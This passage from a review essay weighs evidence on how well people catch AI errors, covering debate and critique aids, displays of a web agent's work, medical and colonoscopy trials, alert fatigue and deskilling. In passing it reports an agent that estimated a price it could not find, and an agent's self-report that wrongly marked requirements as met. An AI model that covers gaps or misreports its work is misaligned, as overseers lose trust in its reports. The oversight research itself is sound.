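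The groups may also have differed in patience. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If less patient participants quit because of the extra questions, those who remained may have been more careful from the start.

### Arguments from an AI

With forced reflection, reviewers must still find the error using their own knowledge, which may not be enough. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people check AI answers that draw on more knowledge than they have, often by having an AI criticise the answers or argue against them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple methods on difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

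In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the people also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting GPT-3.5's initial answer.

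Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69%). But people who read both did better on questions where the LLM was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no comparable drop in accuracy where it was right. A good safeguard should have this effect, but they had not planned the comparison in advance, so a new trial would have to confirm it. Reading both arguments also made people less confident in the LLM's answers. Since most of those answers were right, this made the probabilities people gave less accurate on average.

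Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 (37.5%) of the 192 cases where the LLM's initial answer was wrong. This overstates how well they caught errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the LLM switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, and in others people clicked the wrong button or learned nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues found that people succeeded through their questioning in only 40 cases, or 21% of the 192. In those cases, people often got the LLM to contradict itself, which might not work with a more consistent model.

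Their other experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

The list did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Those with the list did not catch more errors, and they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right. The quality of the lists was part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert.

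In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three true statements in a wrong answer may become more convinced of its conclusion. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. But ten people are too few to show that people check better without AI, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

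Experiments on debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges, have had more encouraging results. Recchia and colleagues cite two, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, in which people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. But the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always trusted it would have scored only 50%. It is harder for debate to beat an adviser that picks its own answer and is right 75% of the time, because anyone who always trusts that adviser will score 75%.

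Kenton and colleagues ran this harder comparison with weak LLMs as judges instead of humans. Debate had no consistent advantage overall. It helped when the stronger AI was wrong but hurt when that AI was right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which debate or a similar method had helped human judges do better than they did by consulting a modern AI that chose its own answer.

### Displays of an agent's work

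An agent that browses the web may take dozens of steps before it gives an answer, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how to display these steps, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent whose interface shows a written log and screenshots of its actions.

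The first study looked at how people used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the log. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took the longest to use. The comparison was exploratory, and each display came with different tasks, so the errors in the checklist tasks may have been easier to spot. People's comments suggest that they often accepted a wrong answer because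 the agent's overall approach looked reasonable. This may explain why the flowchart did badly, since it made the approach prominent but hid mistakes within each step.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display that combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Every participant used both the old and the new display, and half of the answers they checked were wrong. The researchers report accuracy of 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. Their other figures can be used to calculate how many errors people caught.

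| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not raise the catch rate. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false overrides. People took less time to catch errors with the display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right.

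The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Check marks from an independent source might have a different effect. The size of the effect on confidence is also uncertain, because the confidence interval extends from almost no effect to a very large one.

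### Do people keep the gains from a better model?

As AI models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and are more at risk of making good work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a preregistered trial that shows how this may affect the final result. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 LLMs chosen at random. Experts graded the work on a scale from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay.

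For written and analytical tasks, Merali also had the LLMs' own answers graded. Their scores rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, and Merali found no sign that the score with AI depended on which model they had. People using the weaker models therefore handed in better work than the model's own answers, while those using the strongest models handed in work that scored more than a point and a half below the model's own.

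The trial doesn't establish Merali's conclusion that people actively degraded the best models' output, because participants never received a finished answer to review. They could use the LLM as they liked through a chat window. Someone who asked it for a few ideas and wrote the report alone would have lost most of the benefit of a better model without degrading its output. To measure the effect of review, researchers would have to give people a complete answer and grade it before and after they edited it.

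The trial shows that a better model doesn't automatically lead to better work from the people who use it, though each year of model progress did cut the time participants needed by about 8%. By contrast, in an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, described in Merali's 2024 paper (also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*), a tenfold increase in computing power raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Whether a better model improves people's work therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on how they use the model.

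Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, similarly found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe this as doing worse than either alone, which is a much stronger claim.

The average also combines opposite results. According to Recchia and colleagues, human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. Pairing reduced accuracy in making decisions but improved quality in creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no clear effect.

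Adding a person tended to lower performance on tasks where the AI was better, and models have since overtaken people on many more tasks. The 2026 update for generative AI again found that human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither review shows that accuracy must fall when people check an AI that outperforms them. In the LSAT experiment, people did worse than the AI when they used one display and better than it when they used another.

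### What a null result rules out

Several of these safeguards had no significant effect, but most of the trials were too small to show that such safeguards don't work. Suppose a new display would raise the catch rate from 54%, as in the last Magentic-UI study, to 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 375 reviews of wrong answers with each display, and more if the same people did many of the reviews. That study had 24, so its result is compatible with either a useful improvement or some harm.

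A larger trial can rule out a large benefit, but only for the safeguard it tested. If highlighting X-rays doesn't help clinicians, written explanations or a display comparing the AI's reading with an earlier scan might still help. When experts find a list of points to check mostly unhelpful, a trial of that list is a poor test of what better advice could do. These trials also used tasks with known right answers, so they provide little evidence about whether explanations help when nobody knows the right answer.

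A null result still helps people decide whether to rely on the display that was tested. A hospital that bought an AI tool with highlighted X-rays could not cite Jabbour and colleagues' trial as evidence that the highlights protect patients from a biased model. It would need a trial of a different explanation, or of its own clinicians using this one. That trial would have to include wrong advice and report separately how often clinicians caught it and how often they overrode correct advice.

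## Do results from written test cases hold in real use?

Many of the trials described so far were vignette studies, in which people judge written or simulated cases instead of live ones. Researchers use them because they know the right answer to each case, which they need in order to count the errors that reviewers catch. They can also insert errors without putting a patient or a defendant at risk, and they can give every participant the same cases, so nobody scores better just because their cases were easier.

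A written case leaves out much of the job. Nobody interrupts the reviewer, patients usually aren't waiting, and a wrong answer harms no one. The writer of the case has already decided which facts matter, whereas a doctor has to get them from a patient who may forget to mention one. The reviewer also can't check an answer by examining the patient or, in many studies of code, by running the program.

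These differences have opposing effects, as do those between law students and practising lawyers. Time pressure and interruptions probably make people catch fewer errors at work, while the fear of harming someone and the chance to examine the patient or run the code probably help them catch more. Vignette studies can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well people catch errors at work.

### When errors are rare

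Vignette studies also make errors far more common than they usually are at work. In the error trial from Pakistan, half of the faulty group's cases came with bad advice, because a trial with few errors would need a great many cases. This can greatly affect the results. Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5% checks 1,000 outputs, first in a study where half are wrong and then at work, where 2% are wrong.

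| | Study: 50% wrong | Work: 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 300 of 500 | 12 of 20 |
| Right outputs wrongly overridden | 25 of 500 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 92% | 20% |
| Errors before review | 500 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 225 | 57 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but cuts the number of errors by more than half in the study and nearly triples it at work. To reduce errors at work, the reviewer would have to keep the false override rate below about 1.2% while still catching 60% of the errors.

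A reviewer who learns that four out of five overrides were mistakes has good reason to override less often or stop altogether. The catch rate would then fall below the 60% measured in the study, even if the reviewer could tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before.

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

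Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

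The true effect may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, so laboratory studies that give this feedback may overstate the problem for jobs that don't. Rarity might likewise affect programmers more than radiologists, because programmers can see at once that a needless correction broke a test, while radiologists may wait months to learn whether they were right. But this is a guess, since these experiments tested how people search images, not how they review an AI's answers.

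### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists on the same mammograms in normal screening work and in a laboratory. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, they missed 12% of the cancers.

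The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist. False alarms were also less common in the clinic (20% compared with 27%). This is what one would expect if rarity makes people reluctant to report a cancer, but the difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the sessions differed in more than the frequency of cancer. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But interruptions or a heavy workload could also have raised the miss rate in the clinic. The experiment therefore suggests that laboratory tests can overstate how many errors people catch, but it is weaker evidence that the rarity of cancer is the reason.

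An earlier study found the opposite. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic. On average, they did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their clinic results varied less from one radiologist to another.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that this happened because the radiologists had computer aids in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In their own study, they tried to give readers the same information in both settings. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms that they had reported on in earlier years. When they also had the patient's previous mammograms, their new decisions agreed with their clinical ones at about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate group read the same set twice under identical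 test conditions, and their two readings agreed at 0.77, so the change of setting added little to readers' usual inconsistency.

The readers tended to find more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, though not significantly more. This may be because Soh and colleagues designed each reader's set to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. People who reread so many of their past mistakes will probably do better the second time, whether in a test or in the clinic.

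These studies suggest that a test is more realistic when reviewers have the same information and tools as at work. For example, a vignette that leaves out a patient's earlier scans may underestimate how well a radiologist performs when able to compare them, as usual, with the new ones. The studies don't provide a fixed amount by which to adjust a laboratory result.

### Colonoscopy in trials and in practice

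During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps on the video screen, and the doctor decides whether each mark is correct. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). These studies involve real patients rather than vignettes, but they can show whether a benefit measured in a closely controlled trial persists in ordinary practice.

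*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the detection rate was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it. But in *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, Hassan, Maselli and Repici (2024) pooled eight nonrandomized studies from ordinary practice and concluded that AI did not improve detection.

That conclusion is too strong. The detection rate in those eight studies was 38% without AI and 44% with it, a gap nearly as large as in the trials. The pooled ratio of the two rates was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.28), a range that includes both no benefit and the ratio of 1.21 from the randomized trials. Hassan and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

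Studies that tested AI in everyday care provide better evidence of a gap. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, describe a trial at Stanford that found no improvement from a tool that had done well in earlier randomized trials. Two randomized trials in everyday settings had similar results. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports detection rates of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it among 914 patients. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports rates of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it among 497 patients at seven hospitals.

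These two trials were randomized, so a lack of randomization can't fully explain the weaker results in practice. But the trials were small. The rates at the seven hospitals are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 9, which includes the 8-point gain in the pooled trials.

One possible explanation is that doctors in the earlier trials wanted the AI to succeed. They always knew whether it was on, and Watkins and colleagues note that they were often study authors. Such a doctor might search more carefully with the AI on, or less carefully with it off. Hassan and colleagues, quoted in MDedge, argue that doctors in ordinary practice feel less pressure to show a benefit. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because researchers can't hide the AI's marks from the doctors who have to use them.

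Distrust of the AI is a less likely explanation. Watkins and colleagues surveyed the Stanford doctors, and large majorities said they had been enthusiastic about AI both before and after trying it. They gave both answers after the trial, so hindsight may have partly shaped how they reported their earlier attitudes. When asked about the result, 62% agreed that the AI may not have found many polyps they would have missed. Some suggested that doctors had dismissed correct marks as false alarms, which would be a failure of oversight.

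Doctors who already find most adenomas may also have little to gain from AI. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested AI with 1,356 participants in settings where detection was already high. They found a significant increase in detection in only one exploratory subgroup, and that increase was mostly in very small adenomas. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pools randomized trials and concludes that AI helps less experienced doctors. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* found that the detection rate of three non-specialist doctors at a rural hospital rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after AI was introduced, though other things may have changed at the same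 time.

Existing skill doesn't fully explain these results, however. Doctors in the private practices detected adenomas in 32.9% of patients without AI, below the average of 36.7% in the earlier trials, and still gained little, though differences in their patients and AI tool could also matter. At Stanford, the trial data did not show that AI had helped the doctors with the lowest detection rates. No single explanation fits all of these results, and an average from 44 trials poorly predicts the effect at any one clinic.

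### Better notes or healthier patients?

Studies of almost the same tool in almost the same clinics can appear to conflict because they measure different outcomes. The Kenyan randomized trial of AI Consult found no clear effect on treatment failure. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics, independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). That study's researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

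The earlier study was not randomized, but the two studies' results agree when we compare the same kind of outcome. In both, physicians who read the records judged care to be better with the tool, but patients did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients in the earlier study, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

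Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits conducted without the tool, and treatment errors in more than half. Yet only about 4% of patients said they were not feeling better, so most of the errors had no effect that patients had noticed by the time of the call. Some may have been errors in the record rather than in the care, and many common illnesses clear up even after the wrong treatment. Other errors, such as failing to treat high blood pressure, can do harm years later.

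The measured benefit was larger when GPT-4.1, rather than physicians, judged the visits from the records, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors.

### Judges who met the patient and judges who didn't

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much the answer depends on who is judging. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each, received an LLM's comments on it, and could then revise it. A physician at the clinic also examined and treated each patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of these patients, using only the written records and test results.

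| Who judged the plans | Patients | Change in plans with an error after the LLM's comments (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from records | 59 | −15.8 points (−24 to −7) |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | −3.6 points (−13 to +6) |
| On-site physicians, all patients with blinded ratings | 450 | −0.9 points (−4 to +2) |

The on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty to correct. The estimate in the last row of the table is also precise enough to rule out a reduction of much more than four points in the physicians' ratings, which makes it more informative than many null results from smaller trials.

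The difference between the two groups of judges is less certain, because their confidence intervals overlap and the researchers had selected the 59 patients because their plans were unusually harmful or had changed substantially. The groups disagreed more clearly about which plan would do less harm. The academic physicians chose the revised plan 25 percentage points more often than the original. The on-site physicians chose it 7 points less often than the original, but that result could be due to chance.

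Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians gave the LLM more credit for recommending extra care for these patients. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would help them. The study can't separate these explanations because the two groups differed both in training and in whether they had met the patients. Researchers could separate them by asking on-site physicians to rate some plans for patients whom only a colleague had met.

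Laboratory tests checked the health workers' plans without relying on a physician's opinion. After reading the LLM's comments, the health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one test for each condition would have been positive. They also dropped 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have been positive. Their planned treatments for these three conditions did not match the test results significantly better than before.

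The health workers in the study did little better than chance at filtering the LLM's advice. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. The health workers ignored about 66% of the recommendations that would have moved their plan further away, but they also ignored about 63% of those that would have brought it closer. This calculation treats the physician's plan as correct, which it won't always have been.

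Even so, the health workers said that the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The patients were real, but for ethical reasons the health workers' plans never affected anyone's treatment, just as in a vignette study. The health workers may therefore have weighed the advice less carefully than they would have at work.

The LLM received only what the health workers had written down. When the researchers instead gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice on laboratory tests came somewhat closer to the physician's plan, but most of the disagreement remained.

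### People who have to describe the case themselves

In a typical test of a medical LLM, researchers paste in the complete case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) studied what happens when people have to describe the case in their own words. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and randomly assigned each person to use one of three LLMs or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

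Mourão and Juliasse cited this trial for the gap between the LLMs alone, which named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, and the people using them, who did so in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. Some of the accuracy was lost in the conversations. When participants described the scenario, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the LLM. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using an LLM.

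Part of the loss therefore occurred before the LLM gave any advice, and a larger part occurred after it had mentioned the right condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Participants also had trouble choosing among the LLM's suggestions. About 34% of the conditions it mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final answers. Like the health workers in Nigeria, participants chose only slightly better than at random.

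Tests without people did not predict these results. In several cases, an LLM scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but participants who used it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. Exam scores and simulated users are therefore poor substitutes for trials with people.

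Bean and colleagues' trial still used written cases, and its participants were not ill. Real patients know far more about their symptoms than a short text can convey, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The trial shows that most of an LLM's accuracy can be lost when people use it, but not how much would be lost when they are ill at home.

### Which findings carry over

Written test cases are most useful for showing that a problem exists. If trained doctors accept an AI's planted errors in a quiet room with time to think, it would be unwise to assume that doctors at work would catch them. But the 14-point drop in Pakistan depends on which errors the researchers planted, so it doesn't measure how much faulty advice lowers doctors' performance in a hospital.

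The direction of an effect is usually safer to generalize than its size. In laboratory searches, making targets rarer caused people to miss more of them, and radiologists also missed more cancers where cancers were rare. In colonoscopy, the pooled estimates from trials and from ordinary practice both favoured AI, but the estimate from practice was smaller and less certain. Even the direction can change, though. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a reviewer with the same catch rate and false override rate removed errors when half of the outputs were wrong and added them when 2% were wrong.

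If a vignette study reports both rates, a hospital can combine them with its own AI's error rate to estimate the effect of review, though the catch rate may fall when errors are rare.

Comparisons between safeguards may also carry over, as long as the safeguards don't depend on something the written test cases leave out. If one display helps people catch more errors than another in a study, it may well do so at work. It's harder to generalize from a study of a forced 30-second wait, because a participant with nothing else to do may use the time to think, while a doctor with patients waiting may use it to start another task.

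Researchers can make vignettes more realistic by including mostly correct outputs, leaving out some of the facts, or letting programmers run the code. They can also insert test cases into real work, as Evans and colleagues did with 50 cancers. This let them test people under normal working conditions while knowing the right answers, and a safeguard kept the fictitious patients out of the official records. Evans and colleagues suggest using this method for routine quality checks. It may be better for measuring the catch rate than for raising it, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in simulated screening that inserting such cases did not help people detect more cancers than having two people read each image.

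## Do effects measured in the first weeks last?

A hospital that buys a warning system for AI advice may use it for years. But according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most studies of AI-assisted decisions test an intervention in a single session. Even the Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled patients for only 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. At least five processes can change an effect after a trial ends.

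| Process | What happens | Likely error of a short trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | People notice a warning because it is new | Overstates how much the warning helps |
| Being watched (the Hawthorne effect) | People check more carefully because researchers are observing them | Overstates the catch rate |
| Learning | People find out where the AI tends to fail | Understates how well people can check |
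| Habituation | People stop reading a warning they have seen many times | Overstates how much the warning helps |
| Loss of skill | People who rely on the AI get worse at the task itself | Overstates how well people will check later |

A warning loses some of its effect as its novelty fades and as people habituate to it. Novelty fades with time even if the warning rarely appears, while habituation depends on how often people see it, so showing fewer warnings should reduce only habituation.

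Being watched affects both groups in a trial. If everyone checks more carefully than usual, a safeguard has less to improve, so a short trial can overstate the catch rate and understate the safeguard's benefit.

### Why researchers cannot hide a chatbot from its users

Drug trials can use blinding, in which the control group takes a pill that looks like the drug so that patients don't know which one they received. This isn't possible with a chatbot, because people can see whether they are using one, or with a warning, because people have to notice it for it to work. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts on human uplift studies, who described the lack of blinding as a limit on what the studies show. The results reflect what people expect from an AI as well as what it can do.

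Expectations can make a measured effect larger or smaller. A doctor who has heard that a new warning catches dangerous mistakes may read every flagged answer closely until the enthusiasm fades. A doctor in the control group may put in less effort because colleagues have a better tool, or more effort to show that the tool is unnecessary.

Researchers can sometimes partly blind a trial. For example, if a trial plants errors in some participants' AI advice, participants don't need to know whether their own advice contains them. In a trial of warnings, researchers could show the control group the same warnings on randomly chosen answers. Both groups would then expect help, but the random warnings would mislead the control group and could make the real warnings look better than they are.

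Blinding the assessors is easier than blinding the clinicians. The 108 physicians who rated patient records for Korom and colleagues did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or even that the study was about an AI tool. This kept them from favouring records they believed an AI had improved, but blinding them could not correct for clinicians who worked differently because they knew their group. In colonoscopy, for example, a pathologist can decide whether a growth is an adenoma without knowing whether the AI was on, but the doctor, who does know, still decides how carefully to look for growths.

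Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat participants' expectations about AI as a bias or as part of realistic use. These expectations distort an estimate of what the software alone contributes. But a hospital that wants to know what will happen when it introduces the software has reason to include them, because its staff will have expectations too, although these may be weaker after a year.

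### Do clinicians stop reading alerts?

Electronic health records already show clinicians automatic alerts about drugs and allergies. Override rates for drug alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Clinicians are right to override false alarms, so a high rate does not by itself show habituation. But if overriding becomes a habit, they may also dismiss the alerts that matter.

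Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two explanations for this fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too many alerts to read on top of their other work, or they may have become desensitized by seeing the same alert repeatedly. A trial could detect overload in its first week, but desensitization may take longer to appear.

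*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit, and by 10% with each 5% increase in repeated alerts. If the first figure compounds, a clinician who accepts 60% of alerts would accept 42% with one more alert per visit and 29% with two more. The first effect looks like overload and the second fits desensitization better, but clinicians may also reject a repeated alert because they have already considered it and had a good reason to dismiss it.

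Acceptance of alerts doesn't always fall over time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. But the system produced only 2,361 alerts in five years, and many clinicians may have seen too few to get used to them. Yearly averages can also hide habituation if new staff keep arriving.

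### Eleven weeks with AI Consult

Korom and colleagues tracked responses to AI Consult for 11 weeks and found the opposite of habituation. The control group's software recorded alerts without showing them to clinicians. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. This share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

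The tool's measured benefit also grew, though the confidence intervals overlap and part of the growth may be chance. Clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the control group in the first month (95% confidence interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% fewer afterwards (6.8% to 18.3%). A study that stopped after a month would have found no clear effect on treatment errors.

Learning was only one possible reason for the growth. During the first month, Penda Health made the tool faster and adjusted its alert thresholds. It then began coaching clinicians and showing them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. People who know that managers are counting unresolved alerts will probably resolve more of them, but this effect may last only as long as the counting does. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved also got worse again towards the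 end, which the average does not show.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first response was a red alert also fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the control group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. But notes that lacked vital signs could also trigger a red alert, so part of the fall may reflect more complete notes rather than better decisions. Mehmood and colleagues found that judges who took the targeted course kept using JudgeGPT over time, but continued use is even weaker evidence that they kept verifying its answers.

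### Polyp detection before and after AI

Reviewers who lose their own skill may no longer notice what an AI has missed. Experienced doctors already have the skill they might lose, unlike the programmers who learned less about a new library when they had AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 such doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to mark polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the periods about three months before and after its introduction.

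| | Patients with at least one adenoma detected |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the doctors had come to depend on the AI, a trial that compared only the rates in the last two rows would show a misleading gain of 2.9 points from the AI, even though both rates are lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have overstated the AI's benefit in this way.

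The third row also gives reason to doubt that dependence explains everything. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their detection rate with AI should have been at least as high as their earlier rate without it. It was lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Something else may have reduced detection on all days.

One possible explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The study had no data on how long they looked. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the reason for the examination was unknown for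 37% of patients.

Regression to the mean could also have contributed. The rate fell most, by 12.1 points, at the centre where it was initially highest of the four, at 39.7%.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They knew when the AI was off and may have searched less carefully on those days, which they could correct much faster than a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas per patient was nearly the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063), so the study provides no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous adenomas.

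Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in detection across 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. When working without AI, doctors who already detected many adenomas improved, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this robust evidence against loss of skill. But the study was observational, took place at one centre, and included developers of the AI among its researchers. The editorial also describes the Polish fall as worst among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in the Polish study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

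A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), adds that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. But the researchers did not randomize patients, so differences between the two groups that matching did not remove may explain the result instead. Neither the Polish nor the Japanese study compared its doctors with similar doctors who never used AI during the same period, so it is still unclear whether using AI made doctors lose skill.

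### What happens when people lose the AI

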